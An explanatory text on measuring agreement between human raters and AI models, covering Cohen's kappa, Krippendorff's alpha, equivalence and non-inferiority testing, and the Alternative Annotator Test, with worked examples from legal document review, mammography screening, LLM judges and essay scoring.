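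### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two officials, A and B, decide the same 100 benefit claims. A grants 60, B grants 50, and both grant 45. That leaves 15 claims that only A grants, 5 that only B grants and 35 that both refuse. They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 claims, so raw agreement is 80%.

Some of that agreement would have occurred even if the officials had ignored the files and granted claims at random, each at their usual rate. Both would then have granted 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of claims and both would have refused 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, for a chance agreement of 50%. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

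κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. For these officials, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, so they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

Now suppose each official grants 95 of the 100 claims and both grant 91. Each grants four that the other refuses, and both refuse one. Raw agreement rises to 92%, but chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, and kappa is only 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. The low figure is fair because each official refused five claims and they agreed on only one of those refusals.

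A program that granted every claim would agree with either official 95% of the time, more often than the officials agree with each other, but its kappa would be 0. When one answer is much more common than the others, a useful baseline is the score a model would get by always giving that answer.

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa can be higher when raters differ systematically. Suppose two officials, A and B, both grant 40 claims, both refuse 40, and disagree about 20. If each grants ten of the disputed claims, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. If A grants all 20, chance agreement falls to 48% and kappa rises to 0.62, even though A is now more lenient than B. Scott's pi, an older measure, calculates chance agreement from the two raters' combined grant rate and gives 0.60 in both cases. The difference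 is small here, and kappa is better known. But in its basic form, kappa handles only two raters and treats every disagreement as equally serious.

### Krippendorff's alpha

*Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count a near miss as less serious than a wide one. Its starting point is disagreement:

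α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. For two raters and unordered categories, alpha and kappa are nearly equal. Alpha for the officials above is also about 0.60 in the first example and 0.16 in the second.

The eight MYCIN specialists agreed 59.1% of the time and disagreed 40.9% of the time. Of their 800 verdicts, 428 were "acceptable", so two verdicts drawn at random from the whole set would differ about 49.8% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.409 / 0.498, or about 0.18. The specialists agreed on which prescriptions were acceptable only a little more often than they would have by chance.

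*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which four raters place 12 items in five categories, with 7 of the 48 possible ratings missing. The calculation pairs each rating with every other rating of the same item, and weights the pairs so that an item with three ratings counts as three values and an item with four as four. One item has only one rating, which can't be paired, so the calculation excludes it and uses the other 40. Of the weighted pairs, 20% are mismatches, against 77.95% expected by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.2000 / 0.7795 = 0.743.

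That figure treats the categories as unordered. If they are ranks, a disagreement between 1 and 2 should count less than one between 1 and 4, so the calculation multiplies each mismatch by a squared distance. Alpha for the same ratings then rises to 0.815, because most of the raters' disagreements were between neighbouring ranks.

The choice of scale type can matter more than this. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five people who read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how the challenger came across on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 with the scale treated as ordered and 0.48 with it treated as unordered, so readers need to know which type a study used when it reports alpha.

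### How much agreement is enough

Researchers often want a cut-off for "good" agreement. In 1977, the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed a scale for kappa on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, but researchers kept using the labels. Hayes and Krippendorff call their score of 0.76 "a modest degree of reliability", though it would be "substantial" on that scale.

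They ask instead what the data will be used for, and how sure one can be that the data are reliable enough for that use. They resampled the pairs of ratings 10,000 times and estimated about a 1% chance that the true alpha for the election articles was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. The data would therefore be safe to use if the purpose required an alpha of at least 0.70, but not if it required 0.80. They also reject the common practice of testing whether agreement is significantly better than chance, because with enough cases even very poor agreement passes.

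A fixed cut-off for kappa also allows fewer disagreements when nearly all cases have the same outcome. The officials who granted 60 and 50 claims could have disagreed about ten and still had a kappa of 0.80. For the officials who each granted 95, disagreeing about two claims would have brought kappa down to 0.79. A low kappa on a lopsided set of cases may therefore reflect only a handful of disagreements, and publishing the full table of counts helps readers see how many there were.

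### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

A model can agree with people more than people agree with one another if the people's errors are independent. For example, if two doctors' scores correlate at 0.64 and their errors are independent, a model's scores can correlate with one doctor's at more than 0.64. A short derivation shows why.

Suppose each case has a true value T, such as the severity of an illness, and each rater's score is that value plus an error of the rater's own:

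X₁ = T + E₁

X₂ = T + E₂

We assume that the errors are independent of the true value T and of each other, and equally large on average. We scale each rater's scores to have a variance of 1. The correlation between the two raters' scores then equals the variance of T, because the scores have only T in common. If the correlation is 0.64, 64% of the variance in each rater's scores comes from the true value and 36% from error.

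A model whose output is exactly T also has a covariance of 0.64 with the first rater's scores. Dividing this by the two standard deviations, 1 for the rater and √0.64 = 0.80 for the model, gives a correlation of 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80. In general, if two raters correlate at r, a perfect model correlates with either of them at √r. The perfect model has no errors of its own, so the comparison includes one rater's errors instead of two raters' errors.

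Rater error therefore limits measured agreement to 0.80 here, rather than 0.64, for any model whose errors are unrelated to the rater's. If such a model correlates with the rater at 0.70, its correlation with the true value is 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875, which is higher than the rater's own 0.80.

Averaging several raters raises the limit because independent errors partly cancel. The average of k raters has the same true value but only 1/k of the error variance, so a perfect model correlates with it at

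√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

| Raters in the average | Correlation of a perfect model with the average | Correlation of one further rater with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The last column gives the fair human comparison for a model scored against a panel's average. If people correlate with one another at 0.64, another person would correlate at 0.78 with the average of ten raters. A model that correlates at 0.77 with that average therefore does about as well as another person, though it may look far better than people if its score is compared with 0.64.

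This all assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that 48% of the variance in their scores comes from the true value and 16% from a mistake they all make, perhaps because they learned the same outdated rule. The raters still correlate with one another at 0.64. A model that tracks the true value exactly correlates with each rater at √0.48 = 0.69, while a model that also reproduces the shared mistake reaches 0.80. Comparing the models with the average of a bigger panel widens this gap, because averaging removes the raters' separate errors but keeps the shared one. If the true value accounted for less than about 41% of the variance and the raters still correlated at 0.64, a perfect model would agree with them less than they agree with one another. The raters' scores look the same in all these cases, so distinguishing between them requires outside evidence, such as a later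 outcome.

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no decisions. If two raters are each right in 90% of cases and their errors are independent, they agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, while a model that is always right agrees with each of them in 90%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) explains that researchers can observe how often raters agree with one another, but not how often raters match the true label. Researchers therefore have to assume something about the errors to infer 90% accuracy from 82% agreement.

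### The argument over the ceiling

Many researchers have nevertheless treated human–human agreement as a ceiling on model performance. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022), Richie, Grover and Tsui found this claim in leading journals, university lectures and the slides of well-known textbook authors. Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen had already published counterexamples in 2017. They identified 20 systems, across six papers, that agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with one another. By March 2022, only seven publications had cited their paper.

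The belief has led researchers to spend money on new data when older data might still have been useful. Richie and colleagues point to SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of how similar pairs of words are. Its creators collected it partly because programs had reached the supposed ceiling on older sets.

Richie and colleagues tested the claim by simulation. In the first experiment, each case was a single number, and two simulated raters were more likely to say yes when the number was higher. The raters were inconsistent and could give different answers to the same case. Each rater labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. On 100 new cases, the raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model always gave the answer it had learned was more likely for each case, so it added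 no inconsistency of its own.

They then tried to make the conditions harder for the model by giving the raters different thresholds for saying yes, making the raters more consistent, hiding some of the raters' information from the model, and adding random noise to the model's answers. The model still did better in 46 of 54 combinations. Different thresholds helped it because it learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other. In all eight combinations where it did worse, the model lacked information that the raters used, and in seven of them its answers were also noisy.

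The belief that a model can't score higher than the level of agreement between people probably lasted because, until recently, most models missed so much of what people see in a text that they did score below that level. Agreement and model performance also tend to rise and fall together, as they did in the first experiment (a correlation of 0.48). Low agreement between raters is a reason to expect a low score from the model, but it doesn't set the maximum.

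*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) argues that if a classifier outperforms a reasonable model of a human, one can't conclude that it is really better, because it may be learning noise in the dataset. This is partly right. Random slips can't be predicted on new cases, so a model gains nothing by learning them. But it can score higher by learning habits that the raters share, as in the example of the outdated rule, or because its developers have repeatedly tuned it on the same test cases. Richie and colleagues showed that a model can legitimately exceed the human figure. To find out whether a particular model did so, researchers need new cases and some check other than the same raters' opinions.

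### Lawyers and computers on the same documents

A large legal study shows how much the choice of measure matters with real decisions. In American litigation and government investigations, a party often has to hand over every document relevant to a request. Lawyers call such documents *responsive*. When the Justice Department examined Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI, 225 attorneys reviewed 1.6 million documents over about four months, at a cost of $13.6 million.

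Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, used that review to ask whether software could do the job. The law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and courts accept human review as reasonable. They argued that software should be acceptable too if it agreed with the original review at least as well as a second human review did. (They did not set a margin in advance, as a formal equivalence test would require.)

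About two years after the original review, two teams of five experienced reviewers each classified the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions. Two commercial systems, C and D, classified all 1.8 million documents that the researchers could extract from the database. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts. The last row shows the scores a reviewer would have received on the sample by marking no documents responsive.

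| Reviewer | Documents marked responsive | Share of originally responsive documents found | Raw agreement with original review | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 24.2% | 48.8% | 75.6% | 0.16 |
| Team B | 28.8% | 53.9% | 72.0% | 0.15 |
| System C | 16.0% | 45.8% | 83.2% | 0.25 |
| System D | 16.9% | 52.7% | 83.6% | 0.29 |
| Marking nothing responsive | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 0 |

Both systems agreed with the original review more than either human team did. But the original attorneys had marked only 9.8% of the sample as responsive, so a reviewer who marked nothing responsive would have had higher raw agreement than any of the teams or systems. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would give that reviewer a score of zero, and it still puts the systems ahead of the teams. The systems found about the same share of the originally responsive documents as the teams, and their advantage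 came from marking fewer of the documents the attorneys had judged non-responsive.

Roitblat and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the derivation above. A person may classify the same document differently on different days, while software generally gives the same answer each time. Two inconsistent reviewers therefore agree less often than an inconsistent reviewer and a consistent program.

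The systems' lead is less impressive when compared with the agreement between the two human teams. Teams A and B agreed on 70.3% of documents, with a kappa of 0.24, about the same as System C's kappa with the original review. The teams may have shared an understanding of the request that the original attorneys lacked, since both marked far more documents as responsive than the attorneys did.

The systems were also not fully independent of the teams. Patrick Oot, a co-author of the study and senior Verizon litigator, settled the labels for the 1,487 documents on which A and B disagreed, without seeing the original decisions. One system then used the resulting labels as part of its input. Roitblat and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out scoring the systems against the two teams, though not against the original review. The settled labels matched the original review on 79.8% of documents,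 with a kappa of about 0.20, which was still lower agreement than either system reached.

Since all these kappas are low, the study can't establish who found the right documents. The first review, which served as the standard, was done by 225 people who worked long hours, and few of them knew much about the case. The study still supports the researchers' narrower conclusion that a second human review would have reproduced the first no better than the software did.

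### What language models changed

More recent studies score human reviewers and LLMs against senior lawyers' judgments instead of treating the first review as correct. They usually report *recall*, the share of responsive documents that a review finds, and *precision*, the share of the documents it selects that are responsive. In *Beyond the Bar* (2024), Omrani, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the written instructions for reviewers in a live lawsuit. Senior attorneys on the case labelled 547 documents to set the standard. GPT-4 had an estimated recall of 96% and precision of 60%, compared with 55% and 91% for the contract attorneys who did the first review.

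GPT-4 missed far fewer relevant documents and selected many more irrelevant ones. But the senior attorneys could see both sets of decisions when they made their own, so the comparison was not blind. Many of the researchers worked for Relativity, which sells review software, and the rest worked for Redgrave Data, a consultancy.

A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave used a blind expert and compared Relativity's LLM tool, aiR, with a 24-person team that worked alongside an older machine-learning program on about 45,000 documents from the opioid litigation. Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that recall was 88% for aiR and 64% for the team, while precision was 29% for aiR and 39% for the team. The LLM workflow took about 18 hours of attorney time, and the team's took 1,123.

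The expert later rechecked 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had selected, this time with aiR's reasons available, and changed his mind about ten. So even an expert's labels contain errors, but this second check could only find errors whose correction favoured aiR.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the headline figures compare two different tasks. In the human workflow, a document counted only if the older program selected it and a junior lawyer then approved it, whereas the LLM's selections counted without a second check. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so any workflow that required their approval would have had low recall.

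When both workflows required the lawyers' approval, recall was 64% for the older program and 59.5% for aiR. When neither required it, recall was 97.2% and 88%, although people had to read far more documents with the older program. Cormack and Grossman judge the two approaches comparable. They also recommend cheaper machine-learning methods that they developed, so they too have a stake in the answer.

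Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis includes a classifier that agreed with an expert more than the junior lawyers whose decisions trained it did. They measured *overlap*, the number of documents that two reviewers both mark responsive divided by the number that at least one of them does. This leaves out the many documents that both reject. The expert's overlap was 0.32 with the junior lawyers and 0.36 with the classifier, which was trained on just 2,000 of their decisions. The expert's overlap with aiR was 0.42 when only aiR's confident selections counted and 0.28 when its marginal ones counted too. The expert's sample contained only 73 responsive documents, so the gap between 0.32 and 0.36 could easily be chance, but Cormack and Grossman report that it is consistent with earlier results.

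## Testing whether a model can stand in for a human rater

Finding no statistically significant difference between a model and people doesn't show that the two perform equally well, though researchers often conclude that it does. If people decide nine of ten cases correctly and a model decides six of ten, Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small counts) gives p = 0.30, because ten cases are too few for a difference of that size to be significant.

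The same problem arises in much larger studies. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI program with 1,258 people who read screening mammograms (breast X-rays) in the UK. Of 318 breasts with cancer, the program flagged 88.7% and the average reader 87.5%. The researchers correctly reported no evidence of a difference (p = 0.62), but the 95% confidence interval for the program's odds of missing a cancer ran from 0.55 to 1.43 times the readers' odds. If readers miss 12.5% of cancers, the program could be missing from about 7% to 17%.

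The researchers planned the study to detect an odds ratio of 3.5, which would mean that the program missed about 28% of cancers when readers missed 10%. A hospital would care about much smaller differences.

### Setting a margin in advance

To show that a model is good enough, researchers have to reverse the usual test. They start by assuming that the model differs unacceptably from people, then check whether the data rule this out. Before seeing the data, they must set an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they consider too small to matter.

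In a *non-inferiority test*, the model must not be worse than people by more than the margin, but it may be better by any amount. In an *equivalence test*, it must not differ from people by more than the margin in either direction. The usual method for equivalence, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), tests each direction separately and requires both tests to succeed.

Suppose the margin is five percentage points of accuracy. The table shows four possible results. A model passes the non-inferiority test if its whole interval lies above −5, and the equivalence test if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. (Two one-sided tests at the 5% level correspond to a 90% interval, so using a 95% interval is slightly stricter.)

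| Model's accuracy minus people's, in points (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (−4 to +2) | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1 (−9 to +7) | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| −2.5 (−4 to −1) | Yes, worse | Yes | Yes |
| +5 (+2 to +8) | Yes, better | Yes | Not shown |

Checking only for a significant difference can't distinguish the first two results. The third shows that a model can be measurably worse than people and still be acceptable, if the margin was sensible.

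*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination. The trial measured the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The protocol had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, and the whole interval lies below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. Without the margin, the p-value of 0.41 would have shown only that the trial had not detected a difference.

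The same data would have failed the test with a margin of 15%, so researchers who set the margin after seeing the results can choose one that gives the conclusion they want. Readers can also judge whether the margin was reasonable. Here, a 20% increase over the control group's rate would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

The trial does not show that the program could replace radiologists altogether, because at least one radiologist still read every examination. The program determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

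### The Alternative Annotator Test

Most studies that use a model as a rater are far smaller than this and have no later outcome to check. An *LLM judge* is an LLM that grades or labels outputs in place of a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding when researchers can justify using one. It recommends having the model and at least three people label the same 50 to 100 cases. The test then leaves out each person in turn and compares how well the model and that person match the others.

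Suppose raters A, B and C each label 100 online comments as rude or polite. The researchers first leave out A. For each comment, they score A by the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label, and they score the model the same way. If A calls a comment rude while B, C and the model call it polite, the model scores 1 and A scores 0. If B and C disagree, A and the model each match one of them, so they tie. The researchers then repeat this with B left out, and again with C left out.

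With three raters and two possible labels, the left-out rater scores higher than the model on a comment only when all three raters agree and the model doesn't. Suppose this happens on 8 comments. The model scores higher only when it matches the other two raters and the left-out rater doesn't. Suppose this happens on 10 comments when rater A is left out, 4 when B is left out and 15 when C is left out.

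| Rater left out | Model closer to the others | Rater closer to the others | Ties | Model at least as close | Rater at least as close | p-value with an allowance of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 82 | 92% | 90% | 0.003 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 88 | 92% | 96% | 0.043 |
| C | 15 | 8 | 77 | 92% | 85% | 0.0003 |

Ties count for both sides, which is why the two percentages add up to more than 100%.

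The next step allows for the extra cost of a human rater. The researchers choose an allowance, ε, and subtract it from the person's percentage. With ε = 0.10, A's 90% becomes 80%, and the question is whether the model's 92% is significantly higher than that. To find out, they give each comment a value d of 1 if the rater was closer to the others, −1 if the model was closer, and 0 for a tie. They then calculate

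t = (mean of d − ε) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of comments. For A, the mean is −0.02 and s is 0.426, so t = (−0.02 − 0.10) / 0.0426 = −2.82, which gives p = 0.003.

Testing several raters at once increases the chance of a false win, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It limits the expected proportion of wins that are false, even when the tests depend on one another, as they do here. B's p-value of 0.043 would be low enough if B were the only rater tested, but it is the largest of the three, and the correction requires the largest to be no more than 0.027. The model therefore beats A and C but not B, which gives it a *winning rate* of two thirds. The model passes because the test requires a winning rate of at least half.

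"Beats" overstates this result. Without the allowance ε, the model would not have beaten any of the raters, since the smallest of the three p-values would be 0.07. The test is a set of non-inferiority tests with ε as the margin. Passing means that the model is not much worse than most of the raters at matching their colleagues' labels, but it doesn't mean that the model's labels are correct.

The result therefore depends heavily on ε. In Calderon and colleagues' data, almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and almost all passed when it was above 0.30. They suggest 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.10 for crowd workers, because experts cost more and are more reliable. This gives the model the largest allowance on expert work, where mistakes may matter most. However, they say that researchers should consider how serious mistakes would be when choosing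 ε, and that high-stakes uses may call for a higher winning rate.

They tried the test on ten existing datasets with six models that have since been superseded: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral v3. The table shows the results when the models received instructions but no worked examples. Only four of the models could process images.

| Task | Human raters | ε | Models that passed |
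|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the relationship between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| Judging emotional support given to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Answering questions about how climate articles frame the issue | 4 trained raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Identifying sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
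| Rating summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| Rating the quality of prompts | 13 trained raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Guessing the star rating of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| Scoring features of skin lesions | 6 trained raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

On eight of the ten datasets, at least one model passed, but only 25 of the 56 model-dataset combinations passed. When the researchers added four worked examples to the instructions, two models also passed on the summaries, in tests with 100 cases and three raters.

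A model can pass overall and still fail on parts of a task. On the skin lesions, every model passed for colour features, but the models performed poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A clinic that relied on the overall result could end up using a model that assesses shape poorly.

Another weakness is that when most of the human ratings are the same, a model can match them well without being able to tell the cases apart, as with the benefits program that granted every claim. On the summaries, Mistral's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' ratings, yet it ranked first on the researchers' measure for comparing models, the average of the "model at least as close" percentages. When rating whether a summary was consistent with its source, the experts gave the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral gave high scores far more often than the other models did. Calderon and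 colleagues suggest giving the rarer answers more weight in such cases.

### Panels whose members change

The test needs enough cases from each rater, and many projects give each rater too few. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people judged only ten pairs of texts each. That is too few to show that a model beats any individual rater, so the researchers dropped the winning rate and reported only how often the model matched the other raters at least as well as the left-out rater did.

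*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement for such situations, designed by a team that includes all three creators of the original test. The method repeatedly resamples the cases and draws three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for those labels, then swaps one of them for the model's label and calculates alpha again. It doesn't matter which person supplied which label. The model passes if alpha stays within the margin in at least 95% of the resamples.

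The margin is 10% of the disagreement among the human raters, measured as 1 minus alpha. If the raters reach an alpha of 0.60, replacing one of three human labels with the model's may lower alpha by no more than 0.04. If they reach 0.90, the limit is 0.01.

Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, though not every model could handle every format. Of the 201 model-dataset combinations, 71 (35%) passed when models reasoned step by step before answering. With the best prompting method for each, 95 (47%) passed, although trying several methods gives more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

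The results still depended mainly on the task. Every model passed on the restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. Agreement between people on that dataset had an alpha of 0.90, and adding a model's labels reduced it to between 0.18 and 0.61.

In 49 of the 71 passes, alpha was higher with the model's label than without it. This can happen when a model makes fewer random errors than the raters do. Because an equivalence test could fail such a model for being too consistent, Omar and colleagues prefer a non-inferiority test. However, an unusually consistent model would hide the range of people's opinions, which is a problem if researchers want to study that range. For those studies, Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version, or a separate test within each group of raters.

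### Measurements and outlines

Medical imaging researchers had a similar method for numerical measurements before LLM judges existed. Nancy Obuchowski and colleagues developed the *individual equivalence index* to compare a new imaging technique with an established one. With a model in place of the new technique, the index is

γ = mean of (model − human)² − mean of (human − other human)²

If the index is zero, the model differs from a person as much as one person differs from another. A positive value means the model differs more.

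Suppose two radiologists and a model measure the diameters of four tumours in millimetres.

| Tumour | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Model | Squared difference between the radiologists | Average squared difference between the model and each radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 22 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 30 | 28 | 33 | 4 | 17 |
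| Average | | | | 4.5 | 6.75 |

The index is 6.75 − 4.5 = 2.25 square millimetres, so the model disagrees with the radiologists more than they disagree with each other. The index is positive only because of the fourth tumour; without it, the index would be −1.33. Squaring gives large errors a lot of weight, which is appropriate if one bad measurement could change a patient's treatment. A real study would need many more tumours, a confidence interval for the index and a margin to compare it with.

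The index needs a different measure of difference for outlines drawn around a tumour, because an outline isn't a single number. *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, by Hu, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, replaces the squared difference in the index with 1 minus the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. For example, two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have a Dice coefficient of 160 / 200 = 0.80, so the difference between them is 0.20.

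Four radiologists and a program trained as a demonstration outlined lung nodules on 124 images. The radiologists' outlines had an average Dice coefficient of 0.762 with one another and 0.690 with the program's. The difference was 0.072, with a 95% interval of 0.058 to 0.086, so the program was clearly not interchangeable with the radiologists.

*Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance* (Hu, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other measures of difference, including the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. A thin spike on an outline barely changes the overlap but can greatly increase the Hausdorff distance. In simulations with two to nine readers and 100 to 500 images, one measure sometimes revealed a difference that the other usually missed, so it is worth calculating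 both.

Both versions start from the assumption that the program and the panel perform the same, and neither sets a margin for how far they may differ. They can therefore show that a program differs from the panel, as with the lung nodules. But Hu and colleagues warn that a result of "no difference" isn't evidence of equivalence. Because the method already produces a confidence interval, a study could test whether a program is good enough by setting a margin of, say, 0.03 and requiring the whole interval to lie below it.

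### Film ratings and fact-checking

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, used an equivalence test on two tasks. GPT-4o mini rated films from one to five stars and judged the truthfulness of political statements about COVID-19 on a three-level scale. The researchers replaced one human rater at a time with the model and calculated how much Krippendorff's alpha changed. They based the equivalence margin on the difference in alpha between two groups of people who had labelled the same items, reasoning that a model should be allowed to vary about as much as people do.

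| | Film ratings | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters in each group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model passed the test on films but failed it on fact-checking. He and colleagues think the difference comes from the tasks, because the model could have learned common opinions about films from its training text, while fact-checking takes knowledge and evidence. They also found that the model's ratings clustered near the middle of the scale, away from "true" and "false", much more than people's did.

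Unlike that last finding, the failed test is not evidence of a difference. Its p-value of 0.155 means only that the study did not establish equivalence, as with the p-value of 0.62 in the mammography study. Replacing a person with the model changed alpha by only 0.002 on the fact-checking task, far less than the average margin of 0.034. The margin varied widely between runs of the analysis, with a standard deviation of 0.030, so in some runs it was probably close to zero, leaving the model almost no room for error.

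The successful result on films also needs caution, because the calculation treats each resampled alpha as a separate observation. Drawing more resamples can therefore make the p-value smaller without adding any information about the raters or the films. He et al. found that the p-values for films tended to fall as they drew more resamples, and the figure of 0.004 comes from 300. The alphas themselves are a better guide, and they show that the model agreed with the film raters about as well as another person would have.

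### Reading mammograms

Tests of mammography programs have an advantage over all of these, because biopsies and follow-up examinations eventually show who had cancer. The UK also has an unusually good source of human comparators in PERFORMS, a quality-control scheme that every breast-screening reader in the country must join (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*). Twice a year, readers receive 60 difficult cases, with many more cancers than in ordinary screening.

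In 2023, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham gave two of these sets to a commercial program and compared its results with those of 552 human readers, 68% of those in the national screening programme. The program's *sensitivity*, the share of cancers it flagged, was 91%, and the readers' average was 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy breasts it cleared, was 77%, and the readers' average was 76%. The Radiological Society of North America reported in *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* that the study found no difference in performance.

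With 552 readers, the human average is very precise, and nobody could accuse the researchers of choosing a weak panel. But the precision of the program's score depends on the number of cases, so adding readers would not improve it. Only 70 breasts had cancer, and the program found about 64 of them, which gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of roughly 82% to 96%.

The 2025 study by Taib and colleagues, also from Nottingham, was much larger, with ten sets, 600 cases and 318 cancerous breasts. The program's specificity was clearly higher than the readers', at 87.4% against 79.2%. Its *area under the curve* (AUC) was also higher, at 0.942 against 0.878 for the average reader. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cancerous breast receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. When the program or the reader also had to mark the right spot, the AUCs fell to 0.929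 and 0.851.

How the program's sensitivity compares with the readers' depends partly on the threshold for recalling a patient. The program gives each breast a score up to 100, and its maker, Lunit, recommends recalling the patient at 10 or more. Taib and colleagues lowered the threshold to 4.5, where the program cleared the same share of healthy breasts as the readers did. At that threshold, it flagged 92.1% of cancerous breasts, compared with the readers' 87.5% (p = 0.051). Lunit funded the study, though the researchers say the company had no part in producing it.

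Results on test sets may not carry over to the clinic. In these 600 cases, 27% of the breasts had cancer, while in ordinary screening almost none do, and both people and programs may behave differently on ordinary cases. The Swedish trial provides some evidence from actual screening, which detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Test sets are still useful because researchers can use them to test a program on its own, quickly and without risk to patients, before a trial.

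### Scoring essays

Testing companies have used programs to score essays for decades. In 2012, David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the testing company ETS published criteria for evaluating these programs that became a standard reference. The criteria measure agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores. Agreement between the program and a human rater should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters. The program's average score should also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, because a program can rank essays well and still mark them all too harshly.

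If two human raters agree at 0.85, the program needs at least 0.75. If they agree at 0.74, it still needs 0.70, because that is the minimum. The limit on how far the program's agreement can fall below the human figure works like a non-inferiority margin, but it is usually applied to the measured figures without accounting for sampling error. A program could meet it by luck on a small sample of essays, so it is safer to require the confidence interval for the drop to stay within the limit.

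Early LLM results often fell below this standard. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on essays by learners of English in which small models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached only about 0.6. The test's author concluded that the method was not ready for practical use.

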